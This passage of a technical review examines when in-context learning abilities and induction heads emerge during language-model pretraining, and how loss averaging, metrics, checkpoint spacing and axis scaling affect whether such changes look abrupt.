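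The in-context learning score, by contrast, depended more on induction heads in models above 345 million parameters. Kapl and colleagues found the same contrast in all three of their 3-billion-parameter models. Few-shot accuracy and the in-context learning score therefore can't be measuring the same ability on different scales, at least in models of this size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy.

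### When each kind of head appears

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens) and function-vector heads around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens). Function-vector scores then rose gradually until the end of training. Yin and Steinhardt had only eight checkpoints for each of seven models, so both timings are approximate, but the gap between them is too large for checkpoint spacing to explain.

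Few-shot accuracy started to rise as the induction heads formed, well before the function-vector scores rose. This is odd if few-shot accuracy depends on function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt favor the explanation that induction heads are an early form of function-vector heads. Many heads that ended training as function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores grew. They never saw a head change in the other direction. On this view, induction produces the first gains in accuracy and the function-vector mechanism produces the rest. They also consider that these heads may perform both functions at once, and that their induction scores fall only because their attention spreads to other uses.

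The metric could also account for part of the delay. The function-vector score is a difference between probabilities, so it is insensitive when the right answer is still unlikely. A head that raises the answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 scores 0.0009, while one that raises it from 0.05 to 0.5 scores 0.45, although both multiply the probability by ten. If a model hasn't yet learned the capital of Egypt, every head will score low on that question, however clearly some head encodes the task. Measuring in log-probability instead might put the start earlier than step 16,000.

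### Training without a reward for copying

Yin and Steinhardt's timings are correlations, so they can't show whether few-shot learning needs the sudden arrival of induction heads. The HAPAX model of Şahin and colleagues provides a test, because its training loss leaves out tokens that complete a pair already in the context. The excluded positions are

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

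In "Doctor Vance closed the door. Nobody spoke. Doctor Vance", the second "Vance" doesn't count because an induction head could have predicted it, but the second "Doctor" does because nothing before it indicates that it comes next.

Under this rule, the token after the second "Doctor" counts only if it is not "Vance". Predicting a literal repeat is therefore always wrong on the tokens that count, so the rule removes the reward for copying and also discourages it.

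The HAPAX model was much worse at literal copying. At step 5,000, it continued a repeated string of random tokens correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, reached 93.5%, so the loss of copying comes from which tokens the rule excludes, not how many. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads suddenly passed a prefix-matching score of 80%. Only one head in the HAPAX model passed that score, and it took 1,800 steps to do so. Of the HAPAX model's ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the correct token less likely instead of copying it, compared with two in the ordinary model.

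The model could still do abstractive tasks, whose answers it has to produce rather than copy. Şahin and colleagues tested 34 of these tasks with five worked examples per prompt. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. They therefore ran a second version in which no example had the same answer as the final question.

| Average accuracy at the end of training | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
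|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Right answer excluded from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The table shows that the ordinary model's few-shot score partly measures copying. Among the tasks whose answers are in the prompt and where the two models differed significantly, the HAPAX model did worse on all but one. The second row doesn't show that HAPAX makes a model better at inferring tasks. When the right answer is never among the examples, copying an answer from them is always a mistake, so the test favours a model that has learned not to repeat. The effect is largest on three tasks that classify or answer questions about whole sentences, where the ordinary model fell from 39.2% to 4.7% and the HAPAX model rose from 9.4% to 18.1%.

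Accuracy on the second version started to rise at about the same point in both models. The HAPAX model had no sudden rise in induction heads at that point, so when accuracy and induction heads start rising together in ordinary models, that isn't evidence that one causes the other. Function-vector heads also formed in the HAPAX model, and few-shot performance depended on them. These results are compatible with only a weak form of Yin and Steinhardt's idea that induction is a stepping stone. The HAPAX model kept one strong prefix-matching head and several weaker ones, which may be enough for that role.

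Two more seeds and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models gave similar results. Accuracy was low, at 4–6% on translation, so the experiment provides little evidence about harder few-shot tasks that only larger models can do.

### Copying, withholding and retrieval in OLMo-2

Different parts of few-shot learning can appear at different times in training. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied prompts in which sentences from two classes have meaningless labels. For example, sentences about food might be labeled "foo" and film reviews "bar", and the model has to label one more sentence. The model can't have learned these labels in pretraining, so it has to get them from the prompt.

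In the trained models Gao and Gao examined, the computation works like a lookup table. Heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the position of its label. At the final position, heads in the upper layers attend to labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy them. Gao and Gao describe these as induction heads that match on a class instead of a token. Another signal records whether any label has occurred twice. Without this signal, the upper heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt, and the model tends not to answer with a label.

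To see when these parts appear, they tested public checkpoints of OLMo-2, a family of open models, on two kinds of prompt with four worked examples. In the first kind, two labels each appeared twice. In the second, four labels each appeared once. They measured whether the model repeated a label in the first kind, whether it withheld one in the second, and whether in the second it preferred the label of the right class to a wrong one. The table gives the number of training tokens by which each behaviour had appeared.

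| Behaviour | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated label | By 21 billion | By 42 billion |
| Withholding a label when none repeats | Between 315 and 839 billion | By 42 billion |
| Retrieving a label by class | Never, up to 4 trillion | By 630 billion |

Gao and Gao conclude that the parts arrive in this order by combining results from two models, neither of which shows the whole sequence. In the 7B model, copying and withholding are both present at the first checkpoint, so their order is unknown. In the 1B model, withholding follows copying, but the model never reaches the third stage. Each point is also based on only 30 prompts. For example, the 7B model's retrieval accuracy of 67% at 630 billion tokens represents 20 prompts out of 30.

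They argue that the dependencies require this order, since a model can't withhold a copy before it can copy. That explains why copying comes first but not why retrieval comes last. Small transformers that they trained from scratch learned to retrieve by class without learning to withhold. Withholding appeared only when the training data penalized answering with a label that had occurred once. It therefore probably comes in the middle because of the properties of ordinary text, not because retrieval requires it.

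A plot of exact match could make the 1B model seem to lose an ability just when it was learning not to copy at random. On prompts without a repeated label, the model answered with some label 60–73% of the time at its first three checkpoints, but only 3–17% of the time at its last three. Exact match on these prompts therefore couldn't exceed 17% at the end. Gao and Gao avoid this problem by measuring the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. In the 1B model the margin was negative at every checkpoint, between −3.5 and −0.5 nats, so the model never had this ability.

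### A later date from the same training run

In another study of OLMo-2 7B, *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that a different few-shot ability appears much later in training. They gave the model small invented grammars. A prompt might define the ending "or" for *big*, "um" for *one* and "nak" for *many*, show that "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um", and then ask for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

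To measure what the model's choice depended on, they first blocked attention from the answer position to one part of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the log-probability gap between the two answers changed. Early in training, blocking the ending "um" in the closest example changed the gap more than blocking the requested word, "many". The order reversed between 336 and 630 billion tokens, while the model's accuracy at picking the right answer out of four was still below chance. Accuracy passed chance at about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 1.8 trillion on a second set of questions. The model could not write out the answer without being given options until about 3.6 trillion tokens.

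Some of this delay probably comes from the scoring. The model can pick the right answer from four by ranking it above three others, but to write it out, it has to rank each correct token above every other token in the vocabulary. As with exact match on longer answers, the score for written answers can rise later even if a single quantity is improving steadily. Yang and colleagues treat picking and writing answers as separate stages of development, but the difference in timing alone can't establish that.

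Their training experiments give better evidence that few-shot abilities are separate. They fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 57 million tokens of exercises that define a label or rule and then require its use. On tasks where the prompt gives familiar categories made-up names, its accuracy was 17.6 points higher for a set of questions and 17.2 points higher for encyclopedia entries than that of a model fine-tuned on the original documents. On the invented grammars, nothing changed, including the relative probability of the copied answer, a continuous measure with no threshold that could hide small improvements.

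The order also varies between models. Yang and colleagues looked at sixteen other series of checkpoints, and four ended clearly above chance. Two of those four followed the same order on every criterion. When they instead fine-tuned a model directly on the task, accuracy rose either before or at the same time as the change in what the answer depended on.

### Moving back and forth late in training

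Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that a model can acquire an ability and later lose it on some few-shot tests, contrary to what all of these accounts assume. They followed OLMo 3 and Apertus, two families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on prompts where a shallow pattern competes with the actual task.

In one test, the worked examples are correct sums whose answers count upwards (8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2, 192 − 189 = 3). If the next question is 68 − 60, the right answer is 8, but continuing the pattern gives 4. OLMo 3 32B scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. In another test, the examples label positive film reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive". The models also switched back and forth on this test, between following the examples and using the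 labels' normal meanings, trillions of tokens into training.

Wen and colleagues considered whether the swings in accuracy might be an artifact of the metric, which Schaeffer and colleagues call a mirage. Accuracy on these tests depends on which of two answers has the higher probability, so a small change in probability can flip the result. They therefore plotted a continuous measure, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one, and the swings remained.

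This rules out the threshold as the cause, but not a milder effect of scale. If the two answers share all the probability between them and the log-odds of the correct one are *m*, the difference in probability is

$$P(\text{correct}) - P(\text{incorrect}) = \tanh(m/2)$$

which goes from 0.91 to −0.91 as *m* goes from 3 to −3. When two responses are almost equally strong, *m* is close to zero, and that is where the curve is steepest. Gao and Gao's measurements suggest that such near-ties are common. In a trained 4-billion-parameter model, they split the margin on ordinary and reversed word labels into a part that follows the examples, 2.87 nats, and a part that follows the meaning of the words, 2.52 nats. On reversed labels these oppose each other and leave only 0.35 nats, so a shift of 15% in either could change the answer.

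In the arithmetic test, though, the log-odds shifted by more than a small amount around a tie. If they are normally distributed over the 494 questions, their average moved by nearly four standard deviations as accuracy fell from 81% to zero. Plotting the log-odds would show the size of that shift in nats.

Noise is also an unlikely explanation. Each result is an average over four random choices of examples, and the same checkpoints gave stable scores on ten ordinary benchmarks. One further training step hardly changed the probabilities, even with a large learning rate, so the state at a checkpoint isn't a momentary fluctuation. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suspect that mechanisms for the shallow pattern and for the real task compete for limited capacity, and that the latest training data determines which one prevails.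 In a small experiment, they continued training on data chosen to favour one response or the other, and the model settled on the favoured response. This result supports the role of the data more than that of limited capacity.

OLMo 3 was still learning from context when it scored 0%. Continuing a count also uses the prompt, so both answers qualify as in-context learning in the broad sense, where earlier text improves prediction. The change was in which use of the prompt determined the model's answer. The reversed labels are different because there the prompt conflicts with what the model learned about words in training.

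### One emergence or several

In a single training run of OLMo-2 7B, these dates range from under 42 billion tokens for copying a label to about 3.6 trillion for writing out a new combination of endings, a factor of more than 85. They should roughly agree if in-context learning emerged at one moment. Scoring rules explain part of the range, but the disabled heads, the HAPAX model and the fine-tuning exercises each changed one ability without a matching change in another. The early phase change marks when copying emerges. Few-shot accuracy begins to rise in the same window in some models, but it can also begin to rise without a sudden rise in copying, and most of its growth comes later.

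Even for one task, the point in training at which the ability appears can vary between runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that string copying, pattern completion and two similar abilities each appear abruptly, but when they appear depends on the random initial weights. Larger models acquire them more often and earlier.

The order in which models learn abilities seems more stable than the times at which they learn them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) recorded when models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, reached fixed accuracy thresholds on a set of simple tasks. Across 45 pairs of models, the orderings had an average correlation of 0.81, and composite tasks mostly came after their component tasks. Fixed accuracy thresholds can produce some of this agreement by themselves, because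 every model will reach the threshold later on a task with longer answers, even if it improves at the same rate on each token.

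## Training loss, and what an average over all tokens hides

Training loss has no threshold that could create a jump, but it still affects how abrupt a change looks, because it averages the losses on millions of tokens, most of which have little to do with in-context learning. If a share *q* of the tokens each gain *g* nats and the rest stay the same, the average falls by

$$\Delta L = q\,g$$

If the loss on 5% of tokens suddenly drops by 2 nats, the average loss falls by 0.1 nats. The model now gives each of those tokens 7.4 times as much probability as before, but the fall in the average is just over 1% of the total in a run whose loss goes from 11.1 to 3 nats. Improvements in rarer abilities are too small to see in the average. If answers to sums make up one token in 100,000 and their loss drops from 3 nats to 0, the average falls by 0.00003 nats.

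### The bump in the loss curve

A typical loss curve is convex, meaning it gets steadily less steep. Olsson and colleagues report that the small bump at the phase change is the only stretch where the curve isn't convex. Ordinary one-layer models have no bump, and the loss of the small models first diverges from that of a one-layer model at the bump.

Olsson and colleagues infer that a change visible in an average over so many tokens must be widespread. Its width matters too. Suppose a drop of *A* nats follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve with transition width *w*, on top of a convex curve with second derivative *c*. The total stops being convex only if, roughly,

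$$\frac{1.9\,A}{w^2} > c$$

Halving the width therefore has the same effect as quadrupling the drop. An abrupt change that affects few tokens may produce no bump at all, so a convex loss curve is weak evidence that nothing abrupt happened.

Other events also affect the loss curve in the small models. The cut in weight decay at about 5 billion tokens causes a slight deviation, and one six-layer model has a spike that Olsson and colleagues can't explain. The learning rate rose during the first 1.5 billion tokens, a period that overlaps with the phase change in these models. But the one-layer models trained on the same schedule and have no bump, so the schedule alone can't have caused the bump in the others.

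### Opposite changes in single tokens

Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on each token in the opening of *Harry Potter* at the start and end of the phase change. Most of the changes were in repeated text. "The Dursleys" is four tokens long and appears several times. Its last token, "leys", became much easier to predict once the model could copy it from an earlier occurrence. The "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, and the model now wrongly predicted it again.

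Changes like these partly cancel in the average. If the loss falls by 2 nats on 6% of tokens and rises by 1 nat on another 2%, the average falls by 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10 nats, the same as in the first example, although 8% of tokens have changed instead of 5%. If the total decrease and total increase were equal, the average would stay flat however abrupt the changes were.

Olsson and colleagues get around this with a principal component analysis of the per-token losses:

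1. They take 10,000 texts and pick one token from each, using the same tokens for every checkpoint.
2. For each checkpoint, they list the log-probabilities that the model gives to these tokens. The list is a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions.
3. They pool the points from several models and find the direction along which the points vary most. They then find the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation.
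4. They plot every checkpoint by its position along these two directions, so that each training run becomes a path on a flat map.

The average loss also measures position along one direction in this space, the one that weights all tokens equally. If one token's loss goes from 3 to 2 and another's from 4 to 5, the point moves at right angles to that direction, so the average doesn't change. The principal components can capture this movement if it accounts for enough of the variation.

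In models with more than one layer, the path turns sharply during the phase change, but in the one-layer model it doesn't. A turn means that the loss has started to change on a different mix of tokens, but it doesn't show how fast. The map has no time axis, so only the spacing of the checkpoints along the path indicates speed.

The turn seems to come from induction heads. In the small models, removing one of these heads tends to move the per-token losses back towards their values before the phase change. Removing one particular head in a six-layer model has a similar effect, but it isn't an induction head, and Olsson and colleagues don't know what it does.

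### A smooth curve as a sum of small jumps

If the average can hide one abrupt change, it might hide thousands. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, or quanta, each of which the network has either learned or not. Suppose the *k*-th most common piece matters for a share of tokens

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

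and that learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by a fixed amount. After *n* pieces, the loss that remains to be removed is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If the time to learn a piece is inversely proportional to $p_k$, then *n* grows as $t^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and

$$L(t) - L_\infty \propto t^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

This is a smooth power law, even though every piece arrives in a jump.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks. For each subtask, a small network had to decide whether three particular bits contained an odd number of 1s. Some subtasks came up far more often than others. The loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the overall loss fell smoothly.

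The hypothesis fit real text less well. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on a few tokens dropped at one particular size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several. They call the tokens in this larger group polygenic, since under their hypothesis each must depend on many quanta. That may be right, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any gradual curve could count as a series of jumps too small to see. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quanta model also usually underestimates the exponent with which loss falls over training steps.

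Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) later measured how much averaging broadens a transition. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, they trained a network on 64 tasks of the same kind and found that the transition in the average was 22.6 times as broad as the median single-task transition. This ratio depends on how unequal they made the task frequencies, because the network tended to learn frequent tasks first.

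They also produced a staircase in the loss on a single task. The answer combined two yes-or-no parts, and knowing one part was enough to determine the answer half the time. When the network learned one part, the loss fell to about half a bit (0.35 nats). It stayed there until the network learned the other part, then fell again. So even the loss on one kind of question can be a sum of separate jumps.

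Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for the same pattern in ordinary training data. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each test token *i*:

$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\left[1 - \sigma\big(\lambda_i(t-\tau_i)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

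Here $\tau_i$ is the middle of the drop, $\Delta_i$ its size and $\lambda_i$ its sharpness. The average of the fitted curves matched the measured loss almost exactly. Wang and colleagues then gave every token the same shape of drop, shifted to its own $\tau_i$, and this still reproduced the slope of the average loss well.

That success is weaker evidence for abrupt learning than it seems. Wang and colleagues point out that when the drops are spread over the whole run, the average depends mainly on their timing and hardly at all on their shape. Broader drops would therefore have given nearly the same average. The team also assumed the drops were S-shaped, without testing that against a more gradual curve with as many parameters. The median drop is about 0.8 nats, which only a little more than doubles a token's probability, so "learned" is a strong word for what happens to a typical token.

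### Splitting the loss by direction in the weights

If one token benefits from several abrupt changes, separating tokens isn't enough. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore also split the loss on each token by the direction in which the weights moved. For a direction *b*, they add up its contributions over successive checkpoints with weights $\theta_i$:

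$$L_b(x,t) \approx \sum_{i<t} \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_i)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{i+1}-\theta_i\rangle$$

The first factor is how steeply the loss on token *x* changes along *b*, and the second is how far the weights moved along *b*. The full method also adds a small correction for curvature. It uses the directions in which the loss surface curves most at successive checkpoints. For each direction, it then groups tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

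The first test used a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well but didn't isolate carrying. In the best group, 51% of the tokens involved a carry. Splitting by direction gave a group in which 97% of the tokens did.

Kangaslahti and colleagues count a group as having a hidden breakthrough if its curve bends most, on average, after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss has levelled off. This was true of 35.5% of the groups from the split loss and none of the groups from the ordinary loss.

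A 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia gave similar results for grammar. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Two other groups moved in opposite directions, much like "Dursleys" and "Mrs Potter". The first contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and the second contained similar-looking phrases that don't rename it, such as items in a list.

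These jumps reflect the model's behaviour less directly than jumps in the loss on a token. Movement along one direction can lower the loss abruptly while movement along others offsets the change or spreads it out, in which case the model's predictions improve smoothly. Such a jump may help locate a mechanism, but a user of the model wouldn't notice a sudden change.

### Abrupt changes in attention under a smooth accuracy curve

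Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, found a similar mismatch in a setting that requires in-context learning. Each prompt contains four items, each followed by its label, and then a query item whose label the model must predict. The three possible tasks assign labels to the 64 classes of item differently. The query's class isn't deliberately included among the examples, so the model can't rely on copying the answer and has to work out from the examples which task applies.

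The two-layer model, with one attention head per layer, went through three stages, each with its own circuit (parts that together carry out a computation).

| Circuit | Main attention in layer 1 | Main attention in layer 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the examples | Query to itself | Query to itself | 30–40% |
| Uses the labels only | Query to the labels | Query to itself | About 75% |
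| Uses whole examples | Each label to its item | Query to the labels | 100% |

The labels alone help because they can rule out answers. In a simplified version with two tasks and no repeated labels, the query has two possible answers. If one of them is already paired with another item in the prompt, the other answer must be right.

Minegishi and colleagues follow the circuits with three measures. If $p_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from position *i* to position *j*, then the items are at positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, the labels at 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the query at 9:

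$$\text{bigram} = p_{9,9}, \qquad \text{label attention} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_{9,2k}, \qquad \text{chunk example} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_{2k,2k-1}$$

In the one-head model, these measures shifted at the steps where accuracy jumped. With two or more heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly. In the two-head model, one head stayed in the circuit that ignores the examples, while the other ended up in the circuit that uses them fully. Around step 30,000, this second head passed through the labels-only pattern, and its measures changed markedly though accuracy did not jump.

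The model is tested only on the query's label, so a mixture of easy and hard kinds of token can't explain the smooth accuracy curve. Minegishi and colleagues attribute it to the heads developing different circuits in parallel. Averaging over prompts could also contribute. They judge from the plots that attention changes abruptly, but they give no transition widths, and the softmax would make a steady change in the underlying scores look steeper. Still, accuracy changes smoothly here while the continuous measures change suddenly, which reverses the usual complaint that accuracy makes gradual change look abrupt.

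### Averaging over prompts and random seeds

A plot often averages over prompts or random seeds as well as tokens, and this too widens a transition if the cases change at different times. Suppose every case goes through the same total change. Its slope then works like a probability distribution over time, with a standard deviation that measures how spread out the change is. For the average of many cases,

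$$\sigma_{\text{average}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{case}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{timing}}^2$$

where $\sigma_{\text{case}}$ is the spread within one case and $\sigma_{\text{timing}}$ is the spread of their midpoints.

For bell-shaped slopes, the transition width is 2.56 standard deviations. If each run has a $\sigma_{\text{case}}$ of 0.1 billion tokens, its width is 0.26 billion. If the midpoints vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 billion, the average curve has a width of 1.31 billion, five times that of a single run. If they vary by 0.05 billion, the width is 0.29 billion, so averaging widens the transition only slightly.

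Averaging over seeds probably distorts the results for induction heads only slightly, because onsets were similar in the repeat runs by Aoyama and colleagues. The abilities in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* emerge at different times depending on the seed, so averaging could make several sudden rises look like a gradual one.

### Whether splitting a curve always produces jumps

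Any smooth falling curve can be approximated as closely as one likes by a sum of small steps, so evidence that the steps are real has to come from curves that researchers measure separately. Sometimes those curves show no steps. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) examined tasks on which performance jumps as models get larger, and found that models learn these tasks gradually during training, with large fluctuations between checkpoints.

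A gradual curve for a single task can still hide jumps, because it averages over many questions. In one synthetic task, a model even learns the tokens of a single answer one at a time. But if researchers split the data further whenever a curve looks gradual, they will end up looking at single tokens, where noise alone produces jumps.

If a token's loss improves very slowly over 100 checkpoints, with random noise of 0.3 nats at each, the largest drop between neighbouring checkpoints will typically be about 1 nat by chance. If researchers date every token by its largest drop and line the curves up at those dates, the average will have a clear step in the middle although no token had one. The rule Kangaslahti and colleagues use has a related weakness. It picks the point where a curve bends most, which every curve has, so a date after step 1,000 doesn't prove there was a jump.

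Their best safeguard is a comparison with random directions in the weights, which gave hidden breakthroughs in only 3.1% of groups, so the method doesn't find them everywhere. But a random direction among 9 million dimensions captures very little of what happens in training, so its curves may contain too little signal to show one. The researchers also take the high-curvature directions from the same run in which they look for jumps.

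A second training run is a stricter control, because noise won't produce the same drop at the same time twice. Wang and colleagues show example tokens whose loss falls at similar points in three runs. They also compared two runs on an artificial arithmetic task with different mixtures of training data, and the order in which the models learned 5,955 test examples correlated at 0.87. So the timing of the drops is largely real. To test whether the drops are also sharp, one could align each token's loss curve from the second run using the time its loss dropped in the first. Steps that came from noise would disappear, while narrow drops would remain if their timing matched closely enough between runs.

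For in-context learning, researchers can also choose the groups before looking at any curve, by separating the tokens that an induction head could predict from the rest. Random groups of the same size, drawn from the same texts, would show how much of a jump comes from noise and how much was already in the average. A one-layer model run on the same text provides another check, because it can't form induction heads. If the losses on the tokens an induction head could predict drop together in the two-layer model, but not in the one-layer model, and the losses in the random groups don't drop together either, then splitting the tokens didn't create the jump.

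## Checkpoint spacing, the horizontal axis and rules for dating a jump

How abrupt a change looks also depends on the horizontal axis. Olsson and colleagues place the phase change between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. That window takes up 0.8% of a linear axis that runs from 0 to 300 billion tokens. On a logarithmic axis, every doubling of the token count has the same length. The window is one doubling, and there are about 18 doublings between 1 million and 300 billion tokens, so it takes up 5.5% of a logarithmic axis covering that range.

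If *m* is the metric and *t* the number of training tokens, the slope on a logarithmic axis is

$$\frac{dm}{d\ln t} = t\,\frac{dm}{dt}$$

A logarithmic axis makes early changes look flatter and late ones steeper. A score that rises at a constant rate from 0 to 1 over 300 billion tokens looks flat for most of a logarithmic plot, then goes from 10% to 90% within 17% of the width. A score that gains the same amount with every doubling of the token count is a straight line on the logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, it completes 63% of its rise in the first 1% of the run and looks like a jump followed by a near-plateau.

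Olsson and colleagues use linear axes for their small models and mostly logarithmic ones for the full-scale models, so the steepness of the two sets of curves can't be compared by eye. Models can still be compared at the same token count, because the factor *t* is the same for each. For example, they found that the ranking of models by how fast the loss was falling reversed at the phase change, and it would reverse on a linear axis too.

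### What the gap between two checkpoints can show

*Pythia* (2023), which introduced the Pythia models, describes checkpoints at step 0, at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and then at every thousandth step. Each step processes 2,097,152 tokens, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), so the later checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart and the full run of 143,000 steps comes to 300 billion. Steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 fall at 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 billion tokens, so only step 2,000 is inside the window from 2.5 to 5 billion. The full-scale models of 2022, saved at doublings, have the same problem.

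Suppose a metric has completed less than 10% of its change at one checkpoint, $t_1$, and more than 90% at the next, $t_2$. If it never falls, its transition width *w* satisfies

$$w < t_2 - t_1$$

That is all the two checkpoints can show. The metric could have jumped in a single step, climbed in a straight line or gone up in several stairs, and the plot would look the same, because the plotting program draws the line between the points. A lower limit on the width requires at least two checkpoints during the rise. If the checkpoints are *d* tokens apart and *n* of them, at least one, fall between 10% and 90% of the change, then

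$$(n-1)\,d \;\le\; w \;<\; (n+1)\,d$$

If only one of Pythia's later checkpoints falls on the rise, the rise could be anywhere from zero to 4.2 billion tokens wide. The small models of 2022 have a checkpoint about every 50 million tokens. If 20 of their checkpoints fall on the rise, it is between 0.95 and 1.05 billion tokens wide.

When checkpoints are saved each time the number of training tokens doubles, each gap is as long as all the training before it. A jump between the checkpoint at 2.1 billion tokens and the next one took at most 2.1 billion tokens, while a jump between the checkpoint at 69 billion and the next could have taken up to 69 billion. The two jumps look equally steep on a logarithmic axis.

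The condition that the metric never falls also matters. In the arithmetic test by Wen and colleagues, OLMo 3 32B's accuracy fell to zero and recovered within 40 billion tokens. Without the checkpoint in between, its accuracy would have appeared unchanged.

Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only available family with early enough checkpoints for studying induction heads. They noted that the original OLMo models have one every 1,000 steps, so the first comes after 4 billion tokens, probably too late. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared the public alternatives and found that OLMo-2 7B has checkpoints from step 150. The paper uses those at steps 600, 700, 850, 900 and 1,000, which at about 4.2 million tokens per step all fall inside the 2022 window, where Pythia has one. Most other families have fewer early checkpoints. Olmo 3 has none between steps 0 and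 1,000, TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint comes at 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3's are about 94 billion tokens apart.

### Steps or tokens

Within one run at a constant batch size, switching from steps to tokens only rescales the axis. Between runs with different batch sizes, it can reverse which run forms induction heads first. The onset formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts that with smaller batches, induction heads form after more steps but fewer tokens. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, it puts the onset at about 2,800 steps for batches of 16 sequences and about 780 steps for batches of 512, although the larger batches need about nine times as many tokens.

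Aoyama and colleagues plotted their curves against both steps and tokens to check whether the shift arose only because larger updates contain more tokens. If it had, the curves would have lined up on the token axis, but the shift changed direction instead. The measured onsets lie between those expected if onset came after a fixed number of updates and those expected if it came after a fixed number of tokens.

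They therefore propose a mixed unit, the token-weighted update. If *U* is the number of updates, *B* the number of sequences in each and *C* their length in tokens, induction heads start to form at about

$$U\,B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62} \approx 574{,}000$$

The runs roughly line up on this axis if we date them by prefix matching. Recall accuracy has different fitted exponents, so no single unit of this kind lines up the runs on every measure.

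If the batch size changes during a run, the shape of a curve depends on whether it is plotted against steps or tokens. In the two largest models of Olsson and colleagues, the number of tokens per step increased after step 2,048, at 2.15 billion tokens, just before the phase-change window begins. If it doubled, a curve that rose steadily per token would start rising twice as fast per step, and a plot against steps would show a bend almost exactly where the phase change is supposed to start. Olsson and colleagues avoid this by plotting against tokens.

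### Loss as the horizontal axis

Another option is to plot an ability against the model's overall loss instead of time. Du and colleagues reported that language models of different sizes acquire abilities at similar values of the pretraining loss. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) looks for the same pattern in small transformers trained on an artificial task.

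The task uses series of vectors with five numbers each. Every series has its own random orthogonal matrix *U* (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), which turns each vector into the next:

$$x_{i+1} = U x_i$$

Each prompt interleaves segments of several series, with an arbitrary label before each segment to mark its series. When a label reappears, the model must continue that series from where it stopped. Only the label shows which series the first vector after it should continue, but from the second vector on, the model can also infer the series from the vector it has just seen.

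Models learned to predict the second vector long before the first, although the label is enough to predict either. With five series in the prompt, the error on the first vector began to fall only after about 25 million training examples. To test whether the two predictions use the same mechanism, Daniels and colleagues replaced the final label with that of another series in the prompt. The error on the first vector then rose at about the point in training when it would normally have fallen, while the errors on later vectors hardly changed. The model was using the label to predict the first vector and relying mostly on the preceding vectors for the rest.

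Scoring thresholds can't explain the late fall, because the measure is squared error, which is continuous. But the logarithmic time axis makes the fall look steeper. Daniels and colleagues take their final results from the checkpoint at 62.5 million examples. The stretch from 25 million examples to that checkpoint is 60% of the training up to that point, but only 1.3 doublings on the axis.

They trained four sizes of model, and the larger ones acquired both abilities after fewer examples. When plotted against loss on held-out data, each ability changed at nearly the same loss across sizes. Recall of the first vector changed at a loss of about 0.065 (in squared error, not nats) and prediction of the second at a little over 0.1. In one of the plots, the "tiny" model changed at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

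The chain rule shows what this axis removes. If *L* is the loss,

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{dm}{dL}\,\frac{dL}{dt}$$

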